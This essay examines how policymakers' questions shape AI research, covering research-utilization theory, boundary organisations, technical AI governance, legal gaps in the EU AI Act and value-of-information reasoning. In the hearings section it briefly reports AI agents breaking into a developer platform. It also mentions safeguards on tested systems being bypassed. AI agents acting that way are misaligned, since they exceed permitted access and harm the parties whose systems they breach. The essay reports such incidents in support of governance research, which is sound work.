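# How Policymakers' Questions Shape AI Research, and the Institutions That Connect Them

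## What does it mean for a policy question to shape research?

Governments deciding how to regulate, fund or use artificial intelligence (AI) need facts that only technical work can supply, such as what current systems can do, how quickly they are improving, and whether an inspector could tell that a company had broken a rule. Some AI research exists because someone in government, or someone hoping to advise a government, wanted such a fact. Similar exchanges between officials and researchers took place long before AI, and scholars who studied them in agriculture, medicine and climate science developed ideas that apply fairly well to AI.

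A minister might ask how soon AI will do the work of a benefits caseworker. A researcher cannot measure that, but she can collect tasks that resemble parts of the job, run today's systems on them and count how many each system completes. To get from the count to a date, someone has to judge three things the count does not measure: whether the tasks are really like the job, whether the systems will keep improving at the present rate, and whether a benefits office would hand over the work once it could.

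The minister has asked a policy question, meaning one whose answer could change what a government or regulator decides. If she would open a retraining scheme regardless of the date, the date may interest her but would not affect her decision. The researcher has answered a technical question, one that measurement, experiment, modelling or engineering can answer.

A policy question shapes research when it leads researchers to do something they would not otherwise have done, which is hard to prove. It can change a research agenda, the ordered set of questions that a person, group or funder intends to pursue, by adding a question or moving one up. The order matters because money and time usually run out before every question can be studied. A policy question can also change the design of a study that a researcher would have done anyway, for example by leading her to test systems on benefit claims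 instead of school mathematics. A minister who quotes an existing paper has not shaped the research behind it.

Policy demand is the knowledge that decision-makers need or ask for, and research supply is the knowledge that researchers produce. What decision-makers need often differs from what they ask for, since an official may not know what she could learn from a technical study.

### Why officials and researchers miss each other

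The best-known account of the gap between researchers and policymakers is Nathan Caplan's 1979 article *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization*. Caplan, an American social scientist, described the two groups as living in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on how scientists warn officials about eruptions, the two sides tend to disagree about what counts as reliable evidence, what makes an argument convincing, what makes a procedure fair and how to express uncertainty.

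In the caseworker example, a careful researcher reports that a system completed 40% of the tasks, gives a wide margin of error and warns that the tasks may not represent the job. Her caution is reasonable, because her reputation and livelihood depend on making claims that survive criticism. The minister has a budget meeting on Thursday and wants to know whether to plan for this parliament or the next one. That is also reasonable, because the minister has to act whether or not such claims exist.

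In Caplan's account, research exists and officials do not use it, but "use" can mean several things. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy and evaluation, set out these meanings in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Later writers usually reduce them to three, in which officials use research to make decisions, inform their thinking or justify their positions.

Weiss observed in an earlier article, from 1977, that officials look to research more for help in understanding a problem than for a solution to it. Carrie Conaway, who recommends the article, thinks this use is probably far more common than using research to decide, where an official reads a report and acts on it. People outside government tend to imagine only that direct use. In *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry describes decision-makers who use knowledge to justify their own views. Landry also passes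 on an objection that "thinking" and "justifying" are catch-all categories into which almost anything fits.

Policymakers could use a single AI test result in several ways. A regulator might use it to set the threshold for a rule. A parliamentary committee might read it and begin to see AI systems as more like staff than software. A minister might cite it in a speech to support an AI fund they already wanted. All three would cite the same study, so a citation in a government document is weak evidence that the study changed a decision, and even weaker evidence that a policy question led to the study.

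### Whether anyone is producing what decision-makers need

Caplan and Weiss both start from research that already exists. In *The neglected heart of science policy*, the American science-policy scholars Sarewitz and Pielke (2007) started earlier, by asking how anyone can know that one portfolio of research serves a social goal better than another. They treated science as a supply of knowledge and the people who might use it in decisions as a source of demand. In their view, the people who allocate research money seldom consider supply and demand together.

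Some research portfolios are plainly worse than others. Sarewitz and Pielke cite the "10/90 problem" in medicine, where about 10% of the global biomedical research budget goes to diseases that account for about 90% of the world's health problems. Their main case is the US Global Change Research Program, which oversaw more than $25 billion of climate research between 1989 and 2003. Policymakers had intended it to produce knowledge that decision-makers could use, but its design rested on the belief that a better fundamental understanding of the climate would lead to such knowledge. So far as the programme served any particular decision-making, it served the international negotiations over greenhouse gas emissions. Farmers, city planners, emergency managers, utilities and insurers had little say in what scientists studied.

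Sarewitz and Pielke tested the idea on a small scale with a workshop that brought together carbon-cycle scientists and people who might use their work in city planning, energy, agriculture and emissions trading. Most of the users said recent advances had helped them little or not at all; the exception was a participant developing emissions trading schemes. The users also said they would welcome particular kinds of information. One workshop is weak evidence, and the organisers could not tell whether the scientists had failed to produce useful results or the users had failed to use them.

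Their two-by-two table, the "missed opportunity matrix," separates those possibilities. The version here follows Pielke's later description of what the cells mean.

| | Decision-makers want the research and could use it | Decision-makers do not use the research or do not ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers produce it | Success: decision-makers use the results | Missed opportunity: useful results exist and go unused |
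| Researchers do not produce it | Missed opportunity: decision-makers want an answer and nobody is working on one | Success if they have no need of it; a missed opportunity if they would benefit and do not realise it |

Watermarking fits the lower left cell. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated text, images or sound that people cannot perceive but a detection program can. By 2024 the European Union, the White House, the G7 and the British government had shown interest in watermarking. Yet *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether existing methods could do what policymakers wanted. Cases in the lower right cell are the hardest to see from outside. A procurement office that buys an AI system based on the seller's figures may never learn that an independent test would have changed its decision, so it never asks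 for one.

An old objection to letting policy questions shape research comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1962 that scientists advance knowledge best when nobody steers them, and that steering research towards an outside purpose only deflects it. Defenders of that view add that useful discoveries often come from unexpected places. Sarewitz and Pielke answer that studies of successful innovation keep finding continual communication between the producers and users of knowledge, and that practical problems have often driven the growth of fundamental science. They need only show that some research portfolios are more likely to help than others, which doesn't require predicting discoveries. Their answer seems right for questions with a deadline, though it leaves open how much unsteered research a field should keep.

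The supply of research also creates demand for it. Sarewitz and Pielke give the example of patients with spinal cord injuries who pressed for embryonic stem cell research after hearing what its scientists promised, although other routes to a treatment may have existed. Something similar can presumably happen in AI, since the people who explain a risk to ministers often want to study it. Organised groups can also pull research towards their own interests and away from everyone else's. A policy question that reaches a research agenda may therefore reflect who had access to the funder more than what the public needed to know.

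The remedy that Sarewitz and Pielke propose is laborious. It requires surveying both what decision-makers need and can use and what researchers produce, comparing the two, and then studying the agencies and committees that could close the gaps. A team in Australia tried this over several years with natural resource planners. In the passage Pielke quotes from the team's 2018 account, most of the planners appear to have benefited, but the main shortage was of people able to use knowledge in their own setting, and information was less of a constraint.

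### What makes an answer usable

If researchers and policymakers are as far apart as Caplan thought, someone has to connect them. In 1999, the American political scientist David Guston introduced the term "boundary organisation" for a body that answers to both groups and manages the exchange between them. Researchers, policymakers and mediating staff work together there on things both groups can use, such as a report, an indicator or a test. Some of the government institutes that now test AI models try to fill this role.

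*User Engagement and Scientific Research*, by McNie, Parris and Sarewitz, describes two aims in managing the boundary between research and its users, which are to meet users' needs and to keep the science credible. These aims can be hard to reconcile. An AI testing body that lets ministers pick every question will produce relevant work that scientists may distrust, but leaving the choice entirely to its scientists may make it little different from a university department.

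Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, supplied the usual test of whether such work succeeds. They concluded that efforts to turn science into action are more likely to be effective when they make information credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if those who judge the science consider it sound, relevant if it bears on what the user has to decide, and legitimate if the people affected regard the way researchers produced it as fair.

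AI research can be technically sound, relevant to a regulator's question, or impartial without being all three. Suppose a company tests its own model for dangerous abilities and reports that it found none. The test may be technically excellent and directly relevant to the regulator's question, but the public may still reject it because the company chose the test and graded the results. An academic benchmark of mathematical puzzles can be sound and impartial but give the regulator no information she can act on.

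A working paper by Cash, Clark, Alcock and others examines water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. It explores how the three qualities trade off against one another and whether each has a minimum below which information fails to cross the boundary. Audiences also judge these qualities differently, so a report that satisfies scientists may not satisfy officials.

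The 2003 study is a respectable basis for the test, since it drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, but it was about sustainable development, not AI. The criteria are also easy to find in a programme that has already succeeded. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, a recent paper on satellite data for water management, attributes legitimacy to respected regional institutions, credibility to leading scientists and relevance to user participation. That may well be correct, but the criteria are probably more useful as a list of ways a programme can fail.

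### Technical AI governance

The AI research closest to policy questions is called technical AI governance, which Reuel and colleagues define as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. "Technical" covers mathematics, engineering, the physical sciences and related fields. "Governance" covers the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. The field overlaps with AI safety research, but it aims to support governance rather than to make models safer. For example, it includes building a test that a regulator can use to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not training the model to refuse them.

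Reuel and colleagues describe three services that such work can perform for policymakers:

- It can identify where action is needed. Researchers who track progress in AI video generation, for example, can better predict the risk from faked footage, and so show whether a government has to respond.
- It can help to assess the options. A regulator may have to choose between making developers register their models and making them disclose information, or between setting rules in advance and judging cases afterwards, and technical details can decide which works better.
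- It can make an option enforceable. Better methods for evaluating a model from its inputs and outputs alone, without access to its inner workings, would let outside auditors check more of what the law requires.

The older literature covers the first two better than the last. Weiss, and later Sarewitz and Pielke, wrote about research as knowledge that people use or ignore. A method for verifying a computer chip's location, one of the open problems Reuel and colleagues list, would instead be a tool, and it may let a government adopt a rule it could not have enforced before. Here the policy question is whether something can be done at all, and researchers answer it by trying to build the tool.

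Their catalogue sorts problems by what a government or another party might want to do: assess systems, gain access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn goals into technical requirements, or monitor the field. It divides most of these groups further by whether the object is data, computing power, models or deployment. It is meant for researchers and funders looking for useful work. Reuel and colleagues caution that many of the tools are speculative and that some conflict, since wide outside access to a model can make it harder to secure. Hardware that reveals what the largest developers are training could also help a state spy on people using chips for legitimate purposes. They also warn against expecting technical fixes for disputes that are really about values.

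### How AI differs from climate and health

The climate scientists Sarewitz and Pielke discuss relied largely on public money, and outsiders could study the same atmosphere. Drug companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, but a medicines regulator can refuse approval until it sees the trial data. Private companies hold the most capable AI models, the data used to build them and the records of how people use them, and often face no comparable requirement to show their evidence. Reuel and colleagues list outside access to all of these as unsolved problems. Even a researcher with an excellent policy question may therefore need a company's permission to begin, and what she can publish may also depend on that permission.

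Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, because developers replace their leading models within months. The carbon cycle, by contrast, works much as it did in 2003, and a drug that passed its trial ten years ago is still the same molecule. An AI study that takes a year to fund, run and publish may describe systems that few people still use, and a safeguard that worked on them may not work on their successors. Reuel and colleagues raised this problem for watermarking, asking both whether existing methods were good enough and how well they would hold up as AI improved.

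Both difficulties apply to the minister's question about caseworkers. The researcher can test only the systems that companies let her access, and the government will be dealing with different systems by the time a retraining scheme has gone through consultation and a budget. A test she can cheaply rerun on each new model may be more useful to the minister than a better test she can run only once.

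## What do policymakers want to know about AI, and how can researchers find out?

Researchers who want to help a minister need to know what the minister is trying to decide, but often nobody has told them. They can listen to what officials ask in public, look for legal duties that nobody knows how to carry out, or consult lists of questions that other researchers have written on governments' behalf. Laws are the best guide because someone has to obey them, regardless of what their drafters wanted to know. The lists are the weakest evidence of what governments want, though they often contain better questions than officials ask.

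### What officials ask in public

In June 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on competition with China over AI. Its witnesses included Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary written from the video, members wanted to know:

- how close China is to matching ASML and TSMC, which make the most advanced chipmaking machines and chips;
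- whether the United States is ready for a cyberattack that uses AI to move faster;
- whether a model that has read a year of someone's diary can work out what the writer left out;
- whether work on safety slows AI development down;
- what an international agreement on the extreme uses of AI should contain.

Research could inform all of these questions, and the diary question would suit an experiment. The hearing produced very little information. Clark said that China was several years behind on chips and that models can sometimes fill in the diary. The witness who took the cyberattack question talked instead about Chinese leaders overrating their own AI, and time ran out before the question about an international agreement was answered. Members get a few minutes each and use some of that time for speeches. Their questions show what worries them, but it's hard to tell whether any vote depended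 on an answer.

Hearings held after a scandal focus on who is to blame. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate queries. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes how its chairman, Josh Hawley, kept returning to whether developers should pay for the harm their agents do, which is mostly a legal and political question. The clearest request for knowledge came from a witness, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He wanted more public reporting on capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators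 then took up his request. On the pace of AI, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave the same subcommittee roughly even odds that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Five days later the New York City Council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) also reports that council officials pressed the companies on this point. The question was plain, but a number would have helped the Council only if it had some idea of how high a risk would justify a law.

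Written requests for information are more useful to a researcher. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and works on standards for them, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI asked which security risks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how to test, monitor and constrain agents in real use. It also asked how to undo an agent's actions and how to give an agent no more access than its task requires. CAISI stated its purposes too, which include new measurement methods and technical guidelines, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026).

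Staff who have to write a guideline know fairly well what information they are missing, so their questions deserve more weight than a senator's. I would give less weight to the replies they get when they issue a request for information, because people with a product or a cause have the most reason to respond. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official summary of one such request, reports that respondents saw roles for government in guidance on implementation, information-sharing and standards. A request for information collects what people already know or believe, so if nobody has run an experiment, CAISI will receive opinions about how it would turn out.

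### Laws that need a method nobody has

Legislators sometimes require something without knowing whether anyone can do it. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research, and found several provisions that relied on methods that did not yet exist. Each provision implies a technical question, even if no official has asked it.

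The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2024 Reuel and colleagues pointed out that many risks had no evaluation, and that nobody could be sure the existing evaluations measured the right thing. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice now sets out some of the procedure. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds little in the law about what an evaluation should include, which leaves companies to define the tests they have to run.

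Even when a company runs plenty of tests, regulators have no agreed way to tell whether they were the right ones or whether the results were good enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI defines an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms or provides a way to check that a system stays below it. EU law also requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate, but *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reports that they have no method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

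The Act also sets a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the European Commission. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues wrote that enforcement would be difficult because no method existed for verifying that someone was training a large model. One proposal was to build chips that report or limit the computations they perform. The 2025 catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance still included the problem of checking what chips are being used for.

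A 2023 US executive order required similar reports from companies until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A researcher working on verification for American regulators could then no longer cite the order to justify her work, but she could cite the European rule.

Other gaps concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act requires appropriate accuracy and attention to bias in the data, but there is no agreed definition of fairness. For accuracy, the law leaves the technical detail to standards and benchmarks, and technical reports on image and language tasks are still under way, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). *Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a partial solution, with 43 criteria that a program can check. In the paper's evaluation, the program matched the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour.

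That evaluation covered only two systems, and what counts as a failure depends on how the researchers read the law. They acknowledge that their eight measures of fairness are a simplification and will miss some biases. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards were late.

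China requires providers of recommendation algorithms to promote mainstream values and stop the spread of "negative information". But Reuel and colleagues observed that methods for training models to follow chosen values work imperfectly and that users can get around them. This was still true in December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute reported finding ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

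A gap in a law is good evidence that somebody needs a method, but the law itself may still be unwise. In that case, a researcher who fills the gap may make a bad rule easier to enforce.

### Lists that researchers write

Researchers also list the questions they think governments should ask. Four such lists show how much the questions depend on who writes them.

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out an agenda for a field that barely existed. It covers the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions an ideal world would have. Dafoe explains that it concentrates on extreme risks because it is written for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize those risks.

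Five years later Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, commissioned the list that Sempere published in *AI safety forecasting questions*. The list rates each question's importance from one to three stars and directs many of the three-star questions to forecasting tournaments, research institutes, data-gatherers or people willing to make a rough estimate. One three-star question is how long it would take to get from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. Another is whether anyone will have found a better way to assess models than question-and-answer benchmarks by 2029. Some of the list dated quickly. One question was when an AI would reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind announced in July 2024.

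*Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (Pratt and Khan, 2025) was written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies. Pratt and Khan ask how agents differ from existing systems, how large the benefits and risks might be, and how a government might run licensing, audits or monitoring after release. *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope. Virginia Dignum presented it at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), its priorities include governance across borders, measuring benefits and risks, and the needs of particular sectors. Dignum also proposed a "question zero", whether AI is the best option at all.

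| List | Form | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Questions in nine areas | Dafoe, with comments from about 40 named people, mostly from universities, AI companies and philanthropy |
| Sempere | More than 100 questions, rated by importance | Four authors, working for Open Philanthropy |
| Pratt and Khan | 12 main questions and 45 subsidiary ones | Two authors, drawing on existing literature and discussions with partners |
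| Dignum and colleagues | Principles and priority areas | 30 authors, drawing on a two-day summit in Stockholm in November 2024 |

Few serving officials appear in the right-hand column. Dafoe writes in his abstract that leaders of governments and firms were asking for guidance, but the people he thanks are mainly colleagues in the field, with occasional exceptions such as Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* names Open Philanthropy among the funders of Dafoe's centre, so the same grant-maker supported two of the four lists. Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament, co-wrote the roadmap. Even so, Alayande, who attended the Stockholm summit, reports in *How do we foster inclusive and collaborative AI policy research?* that its biggest finding was the disconnect between researchers and policymakers, and that such events too often leave out legislators.

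A list of questions can also reflect a policy position. The Partnership on AI advises governments to gather evidence on AI agents for now and hold off on prescriptive regulation. One of its 12 questions is where the market will naturally correct for any issues, which assumes it will somewhere. A trade union or consumer group would probably have worded that question differently.

Officials who test or regulate AI take part in some of these exercises. The participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Attendance alone doesn't show whose questions were given priority.

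The lists can still be useful, since an official may find in them a study she didn't know to ask for. But researchers often write these lists, so citing one may not show that policymakers want the work.

### Collecting questions systematically

Conservation scientists have a more disciplined way of drawing up a list. William Sutherland, a British conservation biologist, led an exercise in 2006 that gathered about 1,000 questions on ecology from policymakers and academics and cut them to 100 at a two-day workshop, where the preferences of the policy organisations decided what stayed. Kellner, in *Choosing policy-relevant research questions*, describes a British forestry project of the same type, which worked like this:

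1. The organisers surveyed 1,600 researchers, policymakers and woodland owners. They received 481 responses containing more than 1,500 questions.
2. They sorted the questions into 14 themes and chose ten to represent each theme, which left 140.
3. At a two-day workshop, 43 people from research, the public sector, charities and woodland management split into small groups and halved the list for each theme, leaving 70.
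4. The groups merged overlapping questions and removed duplicates, leaving 47.
5. Everyone voted by secret ballot for a final ten.

Every participant had voted for at least one of the ten winners. But most of the cuts came before the vote. At the second step, the organisers removed about nine in ten questions and gave each theme the same number of places, however many questions it had. The workshop also had nobody from the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which make much of British forestry policy. An AI version could have the same faults, because the people drafting AI rules are few and busy.

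Kellner says it is unclear whether such exercises lead to research that policymakers use. He relies on a 2016 review by Langer and colleagues, which found some evidence for involving decision-makers in the research, for journal clubs where researchers and officials discuss findings, and for Delphi panels, which survey experts in repeated rounds to find where they agree. The review found no studies showing that simply including more people produces more relevant questions, though this may be only because nobody has tested it.

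Working with a few officials throughout a project may do more than polling many of them once. In one British case that Kellner describes, government researchers wrote their questions with the policy teams who would use the answers, then brought policymakers to focus groups with farmers, where the policymakers could ask follow-up questions. The researchers thought this made policymakers more alert to practical difficulties on farms, and a senior manager wanted more colleagues to hear about the work. These results are encouraging, though they come from the researchers' account of their own project.

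In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires each large federal agency to produce a "learning agenda" as part of the strategic plan it writes every four years. The agency must list the policy questions it intends to answer, the data and methods it will use, the obstacles it expects and the steps it will take. It must also consult outsiders, including researchers and state and local governments. A separate annual plan lists the evaluations the agency will carry out in the coming year.

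This fixes the main defect of the researchers' lists, because the body that will make the decision also writes the question. But the timetable suits AI badly. Agencies published their first full agendas in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and those plans ran to 2026. Agencies can revise an agenda in between, but the Act does not require them to do so whenever the technology changes. An agency can also comply by publishing a sensible plan and then learn very little from it.

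British government departments publish documents called Areas of Research Interest, which list the questions they would like researchers to answer. The documents grew out of a 2015 review of the research councils by the geneticist Paul Nurse, who wanted departments to state their most important research questions. A department's science staff typically collect questions from its policy teams and group them by theme, and researchers or funders can respond once the list is published. The questions come without funding, so an academic who takes one up usually has to find a grant elsewhere.

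Annette Boaz and Kathryn Oliver, who study how governments use research, interviewed researchers, civil servants and funders about these documents. They found that the documents were useful for starting conversations but an incomplete guide to what a department wanted. Academics sometimes needed help to understand what a department was really asking in a published question.

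## How is a policy question turned into a technical one?

Even a clearly worded question from a government department usually needs more work before anyone can study it. Someone has to find out what the department would do differently depending on the answer, and then find something measurable that would help inform that decision.

### From a decision to a study

Suppose the minister who wants to know about benefits caseworkers meets the researcher before any testing starts. They could work through six steps.

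1. They name the decision. The minister has to choose whether to open a retraining scheme in this year's budget or leave it to a later one.
2. They find the decision threshold, the probability or value at which she would switch from one choice to the other. She settles on opening the scheme now if there is at least a 30% chance that AI will handle half the caseload within four years.
3. They name the uncertain quantity, which is the share of cases that AI will handle in four years. They also have to agree whether a case counts if a human signs it off.
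4. They choose a proxy measure, a measurable quantity used in place of one that matters but that nobody can measure directly. The researcher could test how many of last year's closed cases today's systems decide correctly, and how many their predecessors did.
5. They design the study, and write down beforehand which results would take the minister past 30%. If no plausible result would, they change the study or drop it.
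6. They translate the result back into the minister's terms, with its uncertainty. The researcher might report that the best system decided 60% of the cases correctly, up from 35% a year earlier, and that she puts the chance of AI handling half the caseload at between 20% and 40%. She should add that the 60% is a measurement and the range is her judgement.

Since that range extends above and below the threshold, the minister learns that the evidence doesn't settle her decision. That is still more useful than the 60% figure alone, which she might have taken to mean that AI could already do most of the job.

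People often argue about how likely an event is but neglect to ask how likely it would have to be for them to act differently. Danny Hernandez, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made this point in a podcast interview, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020). If a precaution makes sense at a 1% risk, someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can both support it and stop arguing.

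Hernandez thought decision-makers could find their thresholds largely by introspection. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that a threshold also depends on facts, such as what a policy would cost, and Hernandez accepted that such questions remain. Her objection seems right, so a study of costs can sometimes help a minister more than another forecast.

### Starting with the forecast that seems impossible

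Koehler also asked Hernandez how to choose research questions when the important ones are too vague to answer and the answerable ones are far from what anyone wants to know. One of her examples of an answerable question was how much money investors had put into AI companies over a decade.

He starts with the vague question. He forecasts the thing he really cares about, even if it seems intractable, and then asks himself where his belief comes from. That gives him a list of things to look into, and he picks whichever would be most informative among those he can realistically study.

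The researcher in the caseworker example might guess there is a 25% chance that AI will handle half the caseload in four years. When she asks herself why the figure is so low, she realises she doubts AI systems can cope with files containing contradictory documents. She has never tested this, but could do so in a month. If she had started from the available data, she might have spent that month on a standard reading test that would not have changed her forecast, whatever the result.

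Hernandez's team measured how much computation developers used to train AI systems and how efficient their algorithms had become. He preferred measured trends partly because outsiders more readily accept a line on a graph than a forecasting panel's opinion. He also called AI progress one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure. A company can track its profit by counting revenue and costs, but he knew of no measure so closely connected to progress in AI.

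The method depends on the researcher knowing why she believes what she does, and the minister may have different doubts. Hernandez partly addresses this by talking to experts until he can explain their views in terms they would accept. The researcher could do the same with officials. They might be worried about appeals or public trust, which her test of contradictory files would not address.

### What a study is worth

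A study can change a forecast without changing a decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. When the aim is to keep costs down, the formula is:

*Value of information = min E[C(a)] − Σ P(r) × min E[C(a) | r]*

Here *a* is an available action, *C(a)* is its cost, including any harm that follows, and *r* is a possible result of the study. *E* means the expected value, *min* means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, and *Σ* means adding over all the results. The first term is the expected cost of the best choice today. The second is the average expected cost if the government sees the result before making its best choice.

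Suppose a government can set up a testing regime for AI models at a cost of 10. The regime would prevent a harm of 50 that will otherwise follow if a certain dangerous capability arrives within two years. Testing is worth its cost if the probability of that arrival is above 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10.

The government believes the probability is 15%. Waiting costs 15% of 50, or 7.5, which is less than 10, so without further information it should wait. A study is available that would give one of two results:

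| Result | Chance of this result | Belief afterwards | Cheaper choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability looks close | 25% | 40% | Set up testing (waiting would cost 20) | 10 |
| The capability looks distant | 75% | about 6.7% | Wait | about 3.3 |

With the study, the expected cost is a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 3.3, or about 5. Without it, the expected cost is 7.5, so the government should pay up to 2.5 for the study. Even a perfect prediction would be worth only 6, because the government would still pay 10 for testing in the 15% of cases where the capability was coming.

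Suppose a different study could move the belief only to 10% or 18%. Both are below 20%, so the government would wait whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing for this decision. It might still be excellent science, and another agency with a threshold of 12% might pay for it.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the harm were 100 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the government should set up testing at once, even if its beliefs about the technology hadn't changed. So two officials who seem to disagree about how fast AI is advancing may actually disagree about how much damage it would do.

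This calculation simplifies real decisions, in which a government usually has more than two options and may care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average. It also leaves out the use of research that Weiss emphasised, helping officials understand a problem. It is most useful for identifying studies that could not affect the decision they are supposed to inform.

### Breaking up a large question

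Many policy questions are too large for a single proxy. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that groups of forecasters are good at estimating the probability of specific near-term events but struggle with the big questions that matter to policymakers.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to get round this with a crowd-forecasting platform called Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* described three ways in which tensions between the United States and China, and the fortunes of the AI industry, might develop over five years. The researchers broke each scenario into near-term predictors, chose one or more metrics for each predictor, and asked the crowd to forecast them. The metrics included trade between the two countries and the size of the US Defense Department's AI grants.

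In a later trial, CSET examined the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, and interviewed people involved in that relationship to identify the question's components. This is an improvement, because people who deal with a problem are more likely to know which signs matter. But someone still has to judge what each metric shows. For example, trade with China can fall because of a recession, with no change in political tension.

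An earlier tournament shows why accuracy is not enough to make forecasts useful to policymakers. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Index, which tracks AI progress, used interviews to write 100 questions that they expected policymakers to value. Forecasters made 2,700 predictions during 2019 and scored 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so they forecast fairly well, but the score doesn't measure whether any policymaker needed the forecasts.

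In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how informative questions were. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person which earlier events would change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could later mark as true or false. For example, they replaced a vague fear of AI taking over public administration with a question about specified events by 2030, including AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

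Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter. But the result depends on difficult forecasts that eight people made very quickly, and even the best question was expected to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction.

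McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected change in someone's belief, whether or not a decision depends on it. A measure that counts only changes that could affect a decision can rank studies differently. In the invented example, one study could move the government's belief from 15% to either 1% or 19%, and another could move it to either 10% or 22%. The first would change the belief more on average, but only the second might lead the government to set up testing.

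### How translation fails

A proxy can become a worse measure of the thing it stands for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* why this is a particular risk with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark task has to be precise enough for a computer to grade, and developers can train a model to do well at anything that precise. Scores may then rise faster than the model's ability to do messy real-world work. Scores can also understate ability, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires proof that the user is human.

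In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted AI benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue for the following year. She later reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had somewhat overestimated the scores and greatly underestimated the revenue. Anyone who had lowered a similar revenue forecast because the scores were disappointing would have made it less accurate.

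An answer can also arrive too late. In the invented example, suppose the study takes a year and a testing regime that starts a year late prevents only half the harm. If the study then raises the belief to 40%, testing costs 10 and leaves an expected harm of 10. That is no better than waiting, so the study loses all of the 2.5 it would have been worth on time. AI forecasts can become outdated in less than a year. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative, less than two months after she made them.

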